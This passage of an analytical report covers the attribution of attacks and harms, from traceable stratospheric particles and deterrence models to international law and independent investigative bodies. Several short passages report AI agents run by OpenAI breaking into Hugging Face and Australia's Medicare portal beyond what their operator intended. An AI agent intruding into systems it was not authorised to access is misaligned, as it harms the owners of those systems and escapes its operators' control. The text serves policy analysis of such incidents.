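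In *From Particles to Policy*, Yahav, Spector and colleagues (2026) propose replacing droplets with manufactured solid particles that can be traced by a built-in signature of harmless trace elements or unusual proportions of isotopes (atoms of one element with different weights). Droplets from different sources blend in the stratosphere within weeks, and nobody can then tell who released them.

Each particle would carry two signatures. The public one would identify its batch, so that anyone who collected a sample could match it to a declared production record. The secret one, known only to an international authority and approved laboratories, would show which factory made the particle. A country that copied the public signature to blame someone else would get the secret one wrong, much as whoever forged the header in Olympic Destroyer failed to make it match the rest of the program.

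Yahav and colleagues also want inspectors to check how much sunlight a programme's particles reflect, which instruments can estimate from the aerosol layer, instead of arguing about whether the programme caused a particular drought. This is sensible, because uncertainty grows at each step from particles to sunlight to weather. But C's farmers would still want to know whether B's programme caused their drought, and proof that B had kept to the agreed amount wouldn't show that.

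The scheme is much weaker against secret programmes. Country B has no reason to put its signature on particles it plans to deny releasing, and it could use sulfur dioxide instead. Inspectors who found unmarked solid particles would know that the particles didn't come from a registered programme, but not who had released them. They would learn even less from unmarked sulfate, since volcanoes and pollution also produce it.

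A genuine signature could also mislead, because it identifies the factory that made the particles, not whoever released them. If B stole or bought a few tonnes of C's particles and released them, both signatures would be correct and the evidence would point to C. Investigators would need records of who had held each batch. Yahav and colleagues propose tracking particles from production to use, modelled on international inspections of nuclear material, but thieves and corrupt officials can get around such tracking too.

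Three of the four researchers work at Stardust Labs, which develops engineered particles for SAI and is the company behind the $75 million aircraft project. The fourth, Matthew Waxman, is a law professor at Columbia University. Any company can sell sulfur dioxide, a cheap industrial chemical, but if governments accepted only traceable particles, Stardust would have few competitors. The researchers state their affiliation on the first page and say that deploying SAI would be premature. Stardust's commercial interest is still a good reason to ask independent laboratories whether the signatures survive years in the stratosphere and how hard they are to copy, though it doesn't make the chemistry wrong.

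The same four people made the case to a wider audience on December 3, 2026. *Decision-Making on Sunlight Reflection Technology Needs Measurement* (Kushnir et al., 2026) argues that engineered particles can help build the measuring tools the world needs for any decision about the technology. Some of those tools would be useful whatever the particles were made of. Balloons, aircraft and satellites that regularly sample the stratosphere would help detect an undeclared sulfur programme, and governments can pay for them without first choosing Stardust's particles or deciding to use SAI.

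## Deciding whether to accuse and how to respond

A government that suspects another country usually has to decide what to do before it is certain, and it may never be certain. How sure it needs to be depends on how much harm would result from accusing an innocent country or letting a guilty one go, so evidence that justifies a private warning may be far too weak to justify an air strike.

### How sure is sure enough?

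Let p be the probability that B is guilty, F the cost of a false accusation, and M the cost of letting a guilty B go. If the government acts, it is wrong only if B is innocent, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × F. If it does nothing, it is wrong only if B is guilty, so its expected cost is p × M. Acting is better when p × M is the larger of the two, which is the same as:

p > F / (F + M)

M is what the government would have gained by acting against a guilty B, such as fewer future attacks, minus what it would have lost by acting. A strike might frighten B, but M is small if B would strike back. The losses in the table are invented, and only their relative sizes matter.

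| Response | False accusation (F) | Guilty party goes free (M) | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private warning | 1 | 4 | 20% |
| Sanctions | 30 | 20 | 60% |
| Military strike | 950 | 50 | 95% |

These thresholds compare each response with doing nothing. A government that can choose among all three should pick the one with the highest expected gain, which is p × M − (1 − p) × F. With these values of M and F, a warning is best between 20% and 64%, sanctions are best from 64% to about 97%, and a strike is best only above that. Having a milder option therefore raises the probability needed to justify a harsher one.

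In the outage example, an AI system gave group A a probability of 80%, but the chance that A had carried out the attack on B's orders was really 42%. A government that believes the 80% figure will impose sanctions, expecting to gain 10 units. At 42%, sanctions lose 9 units on average, and a private warning would have been the right choice. Overstatement is most dangerous near the top of the scale. An analyst who says 98% when the truth is 90% makes the chance that B is innocent look like 2% instead of 10%. A strike that would gain 30 units at 98% loses 50 at 90%.

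The formula also assumes that the government has to decide now. Suppose it is 70% sure that B is guilty, and a month's investigation would settle the question, but the delay would lose 2 units. Imposing sanctions today gains 5 units on average, while waiting and imposing them only if B is guilty gains 12. Acting quickly makes more sense when B may attack again within the month, or when further investigation is unlikely to find anything.

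Nobody can measure F and M precisely, and officials may disagree about them more than about the evidence. A minister who fears looking weak will set M high. F is easy to underestimate because much of it falls on people in the accused country, or on the next government that needs the world to believe an accusation.

### Attackers who hide behind each other

The threshold treats B's guilt as already settled, but countries also decide whether to attack by guessing how the victim will respond. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) uses game theory to model the attacker's and the victim's decisions together.

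The model has one defender and any number of potential attackers. At most one of them gets an opportunity to attack, and only that country knows how much it would gain. The defender then receives a noisy signal, representing all its evidence about whether an attack took place and who was behind it. It can retaliate against anyone but wants to punish only the guilty.

The signal can mislead the defender in several ways, and Baliga and colleagues give a real example of each:

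- **False alarm.** In 2018 the US Democratic Party's national committee reported an apparent Russian attempt on its voter database. The party's Michigan branch had hired the hackers to simulate one.
- **Missed attack.** While Stuxnet was wrecking Iran's centrifuges, the Iranians suspected faulty parts, incompetence or domestic sabotage.
- **Wrong culprit.** In 1998 the US military at first attributed intrusions into its networks to Iraq and sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi, where the traffic came from. The hackers were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel.

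The defender follows the threshold rule from the previous section. A state attacks if its gain is larger than the resulting increase in its risk of retaliation. Punishing innocent states weakens deterrence by shrinking that increase, which can be small even when the defender retaliates often. For example, if the defender punishes B after 50% of B's attacks, but also 30% of the time when nobody has attacked, attacking raises B's risk by only 20 percentage points.

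#### Why one country's aggression makes others bolder

Suppose a clue appears twice as often in C's attacks as in B's, and the two countries attack equally often. When the defender finds the clue, there is a 67% chance that C is guilty. If the defender retaliates whenever it is at least 60% sure who is guilty, it retaliates against C. Now suppose B starts attacking three times as often. When the defender finds the same clue, there is only a 40% chance that C is guilty, because so many more attacks come from B. The defender no longer retaliates against C, so C has more reason to attack.

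C is less suspect only because B is more suspect, since nothing about C or the evidence has changed. Deterrence therefore involves all potential attackers at once, although governments usually plan for each adversary separately. The process doesn't escalate indefinitely, because suspicion depends on how often countries attack relative to each other. If every country doubled its attacks, none would look less guilty than before.

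The model also predicts that attackers will try to frame a country that attacks often and whose attacks are easy to detect and identify, because the defender will readily believe that country is responsible. This fits Russia's apparent choice of North Korea as the scapegoat for Olympic Destroyer. Evidence against the first suspect who comes to mind therefore deserves an extra check for a false flag.

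#### Better attribution can weaken deterrence

| Change in the defender's evidence | Effect on the number of attacks |
|---|---|
| Fewer false alarms | Reduces it |
| Detecting more attacks whose authors are clearly identifiable | Reduces it |
| Missing an attack entirely instead of finding evidence too ambiguous to act on | Reduces it |
| Detecting more attacks, but with evidence that also fits someone else | Can increase it |
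| Sharpening a clue that was already strong enough to cause retaliation | Can increase it |

Baliga and colleagues illustrate how detecting more attacks can backfire with an invented example in which Iran faces Israel and Saudi Arabia. Iran retaliates only if it is more than 75% sure who attacked. At first it misses a third of Israeli attacks, and the rest produce signal 1. Saudi attacks are equally likely to go unnoticed, to produce signal 1, or to produce signal 2, which only Saudi attacks produce. Israel takes 80% of its opportunities to attack, and Saudi Arabia takes half. Signal 1 therefore means a 76% chance that Israel is guilty, just enough for Iran to retaliate, and signal 2 makes Saudi guilt certain.

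Iran then improves its sensors and detects the Israeli attacks it used to miss, but they produce signal 2. The probability that signal 2 came from Saudi Arabia falls to 38%, so Iran stops retaliating after it, and Saudi Arabia attacks at every opportunity. Some of those extra attacks produce signal 1, which lowers the probability that signal 1 came from Israel to 62%. Iran stops retaliating after that signal too, so Israel also attacks whenever it can, and Iran detects more attacks than before but deters none.

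Better evidence can also weaken deterrence. Suppose US analysts discover a snippet of code that only North Korean hackers use, but that appears in only some of their attacks. An intrusion from a North Korean server without the snippet now looks more like a false alarm, so the United States becomes less willing to retaliate. In the paper's example, the probability of an attack rises from 25% to 33%. Better evidence also makes retaliation more accurate, but the defender is still worse off if attacks do enough harm.

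These effects depend on attackers knowing roughly how good the defender's attribution is, so a secret improvement can't embolden them. The examples also use numbers chosen to produce the effects, so they show that the effects are possible, not that they are common. AI systems that detect many more intrusions but are poor at identifying the culprit would create a realistic case of the Iranian problem.

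#### Which weapons, and which promises

In the model, giving the defender a more destructive weapon always strengthens deterrence, while adding a milder one can weaken it, because a defender who is unsure will be tempted to use the milder weapon instead of the harsher one. By this logic, the private warning in the earlier table could encourage attacks by making sanctions less likely. But the model ends after the defender retaliates, so it leaves out the main reason for preferring mild responses, which is the risk that B strikes back or a war starts by mistake. The model is weak support for threatening hackers with missiles, let alone with nuclear weapons, as US policy in 2018 appeared to allow.

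A defender can also do better by committing in advance to retaliate more after some kinds of evidence, but perhaps less after especially ambiguous evidence. Threats are most useful against a country that is close to being deterred and whose attacks are easy to identify, so the defender should not concentrate on the most aggressive countries. Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, in *The Case for a Cyber Deterrence Plan that Works*, warn that focusing only on China and Russia, and hitting back hard after every attack, would tempt other adversaries to attack and risk punishing the wrong one.

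### When it makes sense to say nothing

Countries sometimes don't accuse a state that harmed them, even when they have no doubt it was responsible. When Israel destroyed a nuclear facility that Syria was building, Syria didn't immediately acknowledge the attack, let alone blame Israel. Japan didn't directly accuse China of cutting off its supply of rare earths, metals used in electronics, to force the release of a detained fishing captain. In *Strategic aspects of cyberattack, attribution, and blame*, Edwards, Furnas and colleagues (2017) explain such cases with a model they call the blame game.

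An attacker decides whether to attack, and the victim then decides whether to blame the attacker. The most important factor is whether the attacker is vulnerable to blame. A vulnerable attacker loses something when the victim exposes it, perhaps because it depends on its reputation or because the victim can retaliate. Blaming an invulnerable attacker achieves nothing and makes the victim look weak. The victim may know which kind of attacker it faces, or it may have to guess.

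A victim who has to guess gains g by blaming a vulnerable attacker and loses C by blaming an invulnerable one. Staying silent costs n, which includes public anger at the government's inaction. If v is the probability that the attacker is vulnerable, blaming it is better when:

v > (C − n) / (g + C)

Suppose C is 10, g is 5 and n is 2. The victim should then blame the attacker if it is more than 53% sure that blame will hurt the attacker. If public anger raises n to 7, the threshold falls to 20%, so in this model it is rational for a government under pressure at home to accuse with less confidence. But public anger is not evidence of who was responsible, so a minister who feels that pressure should be more careful about the evidence.

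The formula is for judging whether blame would work. It is not a standard of proof, so a government also needs to judge whether the accused is guilty. A government may be 95% sure that B attacked and still gain nothing by saying so.

Edwards and colleagues conclude that a victim rarely benefits from improving its own attribution, since an invulnerable attacker will attack anyway. It can deter vulnerable attackers more effectively by reducing their gain through better defences or by making exposure more damaging to them. They also consider large differences in attribution ability dangerous. A country that can't tell whether its rival is vulnerable is likely to be attacked, and may attack first because it has little to lose. Peace would be more stable if both sides had good attribution.

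### When there may be no attacker

Both models are about deterring attackers, and some of their assumptions fail if the harm could be an accident. Baliga and colleagues allow for false alarms, but they assume the defender knows how often each signal appears when nobody has attacked. Nobody has measured those rates for suspected sabotage. They also assume that every suspicious signal is at least as likely after an attack as without one. But a messy failure with many causes may be more likely in an accident, because a skilled attacker would have made fewer mistakes.

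In that model, a false alarm does harm only if the defender retaliates. But a real blackout harms people whatever caused it, and the public wants to know who will be held responsible. In the blame game, the victim knows from the start that somebody attacked it. Edwards and colleagues consider accidents only as something that could upset a peaceful relationship when the victim blames the wrong country, which may then attack in return.

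Retaliation can't prevent accidents caused by a worn brake or a badly set voltage control. The AI agents that broke into Hugging Face are an intermediate case, because their operator had made choices but had not chosen to attack. A threat of punishment might make operators more careful. Sanctions against a country whose company lost control of an agent would do this only indirectly, and they might discourage other companies from disclosing similar incidents.

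A government can adapt the threshold by including every step in p. In the outage example, the chance of an attack after the detector's flag was 27%. If B is behind half of such attacks, the chance that B is guilty is about 13%, below even the 20% needed for a private warning. The government could still ask B a neutral question, such as whether it recognises a certain server. Asking does very little harm if B is innocent, so it has a lower threshold.

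Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose a form of deterrence in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that depends heavily on attribution. They expect states to deter each other from racing for dominance in AI by threatening to sabotage dangerous projects, first covertly and then, if necessary, with open cyberattacks or physical strikes. This assumes that states can find each other's projects and judge how advanced and threatening they are, and that a target will recognise sabotage and understand why it happened. But training runs also fail for ordinary reasons, so the target could mistake covert sabotage for a software bug and miss the warning, or mistake a bug for an attack. It might also blame the wrong rival. Open sabotage avoids some of this confusion, but it gives the target a clear reason to retaliate.

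### What the law requires

A state is responsible under international law for conduct that counts as its own and breaks its obligations. The main statement of these rules is a set of articles that the UN's International Law Commission completed in 2001. The acts of an army, ministry or intelligence agency count as the state's, even if officials exceed their orders. So do the acts of private people acting on the state's instructions or under its direction or control, and acts the state later adopts as its own.

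Control is hard to prove. In 1986 the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court, found that the United States had financed, trained and armed the contra rebels in Nicaragua, but it didn't treat the rebels' abuses as American acts because nobody had shown that the United States had effective control of the operations in which they took place. In 1999 an international criminal tribunal applied a looser test of "overall control" to organised armed groups, but the ICJ kept to its own test in 2007. For the freelance hacker in the outage case, an order from B's intelligence service would make B responsible, but a history of paid work for that service would not.

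The articles don't mention AI, but the same distinctions apply. If a military unit runs an agent that goes further than its commander intended, the state would find it hard to deny responsibility, much as it can't deny responsibility for a soldier who exceeds orders. The actions of an agent run by a private company aren't attributable to a state merely because the company is based there.

#### Harm from a state's territory

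A state can also be responsible for failing to prevent harm by others. In October 1946 two British warships struck mines in the Corfu Channel, in Albanian waters, and more than 40 sailors died. Britain took Albania to the ICJ, which never established who had laid the mines. The court still held Albania responsible in 1949, because Albania must have known about the mines and had given no warning, and a state may not knowingly let others use its territory to violate another state's rights.

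Governments disagree about whether this duty of care binds them in cyberspace. France and Germany accept that it does. Britain, Israel and the United States have questioned whether it does, although all UN members have endorsed a voluntary version of the duty.

A government's duty to stop harm by a private company's AI agents would depend on what it knew and could reasonably have done. When an OpenAI agent breached Australia's Medicare portal, the US government would have had no obvious duty to stop the breach unless it knew, or perhaps should have known, what was happening. Australia would have had a much stronger complaint if it had told US officials about the breach and they had let it continue. A private warning can therefore matter legally, because a government that has received one can no longer plead ignorance. The law is unsettled on whether states must actively monitor their AI companies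 for such agents.

#### How much proof?

In 2015 a UN group of government experts agreed that accusations that a state organised wrongful acts in cyberspace should be "substantiated". The General Assembly endorsed the group's report, but the norm is voluntary and doesn't define "substantiated". Britain and the United States say international law doesn't require a state to publish its evidence.

International courts require stronger evidence for graver charges. In the Corfu Channel case, the International Court of Justice accepted circumstantial evidence that Albania knew about the mines in its waters, because a victim can seldom collect direct evidence in another state's territory. But that evidence had to leave no room for reasonable doubt. For accusations as grave as genocide, the court has required "fully conclusive" evidence. It has never expressed either standard as a percentage.

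The *Oil Platforms* case shows how strong the evidence must be to justify force. In April 1988 a mine nearly sank an American frigate, the USS *Samuel B. Roberts*, in the Persian Gulf. Divers found other mines nearby with serial numbers matching those of Iranian mines, and the United States destroyed Iranian oil platforms in response. Fifteen years later the ICJ called the evidence of Iran's responsibility "highly suggestive, but not conclusive" and rejected the American claim of self-defence. The serial numbers identified the maker of the mines but not who had laid the one that hit the ship, and both Iran and Iraq had been laying mines.

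A government that has to respond within days can't wait years for a judgment from the International Court of Justice, which can hear a case only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction. But the law on the use of force is a reason to set the threshold for a strike very high, even when the victim privately feels sure.

#### Complaints about the weather

The ENMOD convention, in force since 1978, bans the hostile use of techniques that manipulate natural processes if the effects on another member are widespread, long-lasting or severe. An understanding attached to the treaty defines "widespread" as several hundred square kilometres and "long-lasting" as months, or about a season, so a manufactured drought would easily qualify.

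A member that suspects a violation can ask the UN secretary-general to convene a committee of experts, which must meet within a month. Any member may appoint an expert. The committee tries to establish the facts and reports all the views expressed, without voting on the substance. A member can also complain to the Security Council, with whatever evidence it has. All members must cooperate with any investigation the council starts, but any of the council's five permanent members can veto an investigation. No country is known to have used either procedure.

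ENMOD's committee of experts is sensible because it separates finding facts from assigning blame and leaves room for disagreement. But the treaty would not cover the most likely dispute. A country that injects aerosols to cool itself and accidentally dries out its neighbour has no hostile purpose, and ENMOD expressly permits peaceful uses. The treaty also binds only its members. Neither Iran nor Israel has ratified it, so Iran couldn't have used it to accuse Israel of stealing clouds.

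Other law helps the neighbour a little more. In 1941 an arbitration tribunal held Canada responsible for sulfur dioxide that drifted from a private smelter and damaged farms in Washington State. The tribunal limited such responsibility to serious injury established by "clear and convincing evidence". The evidence against the smelter met that standard, but a failed monsoon would be much harder to trace to a stratospheric programme.

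Martin and Moore (2025) regard existing law as too weak to stop a country from starting a geoengineering programme alone. In *Geoengineering Wars and Atmospheric Governance*, they also doubt that the rules on the use of force would stop others from attacking that country. A single country could afford the programme and would enjoy the cooling, while the harm would fall largely on everyone else. They compare this to one state cutting off another's water, which has led to conflict before, though they don't claim that war would be inevitable. They propose a new treaty, negotiated under an existing climate or ozone agreement. Large programmes are probably detectable, so the treaty could at least start from agreed facts about who was injecting what.

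#### A machine's conclusion as evidence

No international rule specifically governs conclusions drawn by an AI system. The closest rule in preparation is proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707, a reliability test for US federal courts. Expert witnesses must show that the methods behind their opinions are reliable. The proposed rule is meant to stop parties from avoiding this requirement by presenting a machine's output through someone who, in the words of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, merely "pressed the button".

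The committee's May 2026 redraft would require a party offering AI output to show that the output rests on sufficient data and on reliable methods, reliably applied to the case. The party would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the system produced the result. A judge could rely on other proof, such as tests of the system's accuracy, only in exceptional circumstances. The other side would also get advance notice. Some commenters wanted to require an expert every time, while others objected that there was not yet a problem to solve.

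Even if the rule survives, it is not close to taking effect. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that any version was more than three years away. In June 2026, the committee that supervises the rule-making sent the rule back for further study, according to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. The advisory committee then scheduled an October symposium on whether the rule was needed, as LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* notes.

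Rule 707 would matter little to a minister deciding whether to accuse B, since rules of evidence don't bind ministers and indicted foreign spies rarely appear in court. But an agency could adopt the redraft's main requirement now. Before a machine's attribution goes into an assessment, someone who understands the system should have to explain why the system is reliable for this kind of case.

### Accusing in public or in private

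A private warning lets B explain itself, stop, or punish a rogue officer without losing face. If the accusation is wrong, the accuser can drop it quietly. But B can also quietly ignore the warning, and nobody outside can check the evidence. A public accusation warns other potential victims, helps allies act together, and puts the evidence in front of people who may find mistakes in it. But it is very hard to withdraw. The United States has never retracted its yellow rain accusation, despite evidence that the substance was bee feces.

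Public blame works badly without something to back it up. In 2016 the United States publicly blamed Russia for hacking the Democratic Party and promised a strong response, but President Obama said he didn't expect shaming to have much effect on Russia. Edwards and colleagues take this as a sign that Russia wasn't vulnerable to blame. An accusation can still be worth making for other audiences, such as voters the operation was trying to influence.

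Britain combined the two approaches after someone poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter with a nerve agent in Salisbury in March 2018. Eight days later the prime minister, Theresa May, told Parliament it was "highly likely" that Russia was responsible. She gave Moscow until the end of the next day to say whether the attack was a state operation or Russia had lost control of the nerve agent. When no credible explanation came, Britain expelled 23 Russian diplomats, and more than 20 allied countries soon expelled others. In April the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) confirmed Britain's identification of the nerve agent.

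Other accusers could copy some features of May's statement. It gave a likelihood, named an innocent or at least less guilty alternative, and offered the suspect a chance to reply. The response was also reversible. But the deadline of about a day and a half was short for a serious inquiry, and it would be much too short for an inquiry into an AI agent's intrusion. Even OpenAI took four days after Hugging Face's announcement to recognise its own agents.

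A government can also limit its accusation to what the evidence supports. It might publish the addresses of the hostile servers without naming anyone, or name the hacking group but not the state. This protects other victims straight away and postpones the harder judgement until there is enough evidence to make it.

#### Protecting sources or proving the case

Publishing secret evidence can destroy its source. In April 1986 a bomb killed three people at a West Berlin nightclub popular with American soldiers. Nine days later, as US aircraft bombed Libya, President Reagan described on television the messages Libya had exchanged with its diplomats in East Berlin. This made the accusation far more credible, but Libya also learned that someone was reading its messages.

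In 2001, a Berlin court convicted four people of the bombing and found that Libyan agents had been involved. The court couldn't establish whether Libya's leader, Muammar Gaddafi, had ordered the attack, and it criticised the American and German governments for sharing too little intelligence. The evidence had been enough for an air strike nine days after the bombing, but it was still incomplete 15 years later, at least in public.

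A government that wants others to join in sanctions or force needs to offer more than its word. It can show the secret material to allies, as Britain did after Salisbury, though allies share some of its interests and may repeat its mistakes. It can let an outsider with security clearance examine the evidence and publish a judgement of its strength. It can also look for separate, less sensitive evidence that supports the same conclusion, such as commercial internet records that match what a spy reported.

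How much evidence a government discloses should depend on how it plans to respond. It can give a private warning without publishing proof. If it expects other countries to join sanctions, it needs to share enough evidence for their experts to test. If it wants to use force but can't reveal any evidence, it should consider whether it would accept the same claim from a rival.

AI evidence slightly changes the trade-off between publishing evidence and protecting sources. An agency may want to keep an attribution system secret so that attackers can't learn to fool it. But the agency can still publish how often the system is right, which suspects it can identify and whether "no attacker" is a possible result, all without exposing a human source.

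### Would an independent body help?

Microsoft called in 2017 for an international organisation to investigate cyberattacks and publish evidence about those carried out by states, modelled partly on the agency that inspects nuclear sites. The same year the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, published *Stateless Attribution*, a study sponsored by Microsoft. It proposed a consortium of experts from universities, research institutes and companies, with no governments as members. Countries that distrust the US or Chinese government might accept findings from experts who work for neither.

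Critics object that such a body would lack the best evidence. Intelligence agencies won't hand over their sources, and victims may not want strangers in their networks. The experts would mostly come from a few countries, and the companies involved sell security products or have governments as customers. An accused state could reject the findings. A slow investigation might also help the guilty if governments had to wait for it before responding.

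The OPCW's experience suggests that these problems are serious but can be overcome. In November 2017 Russia used its Security Council veto to block the renewal of a joint OPCW-UN investigation that had blamed Syria for chemical attacks. The OPCW's members then voted, 82 to 24, to let the organisation identify culprits itself. In April 2020 its new team found reasonable grounds to believe that the Syrian air force had used chemical weapons in three attacks in March 2017. Syria had refused to let the investigators in, and it rejected the result. The public account came three years after the attacks, but it was detailed and didn't depend on any one government's word.

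A body that attributes cyberattacks would have a harder job than the OPCW, which had a treaty, laboratories and a limited list of banned substances. Computer intrusions are constant, and their traces are easier to fake. If the body tried to name a state after every major attack, it would soon either accuse the wrong one or be ignored.

An investigative body looks more promising if it leaves governments to decide whom to accuse. It could check whether anything abnormal happened, whether an accident explains it, and which machines were involved, then publish its confidence in each answer and any dissent. It could also test attribution systems on cases with known answers, including accidents and attacks by groups missing from the list of suspects.

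Its most useful service might be confidential matching. A trusted intermediary could compare a victim's evidence with the logs of many AI companies without showing either side the other's secrets. This might have led Hugging Face to OpenAI days sooner. Companies might refuse to take part, and matching would miss an attacker running a model on private hardware. But a match could show that the harm was an accident before a government publicly called it an attack.
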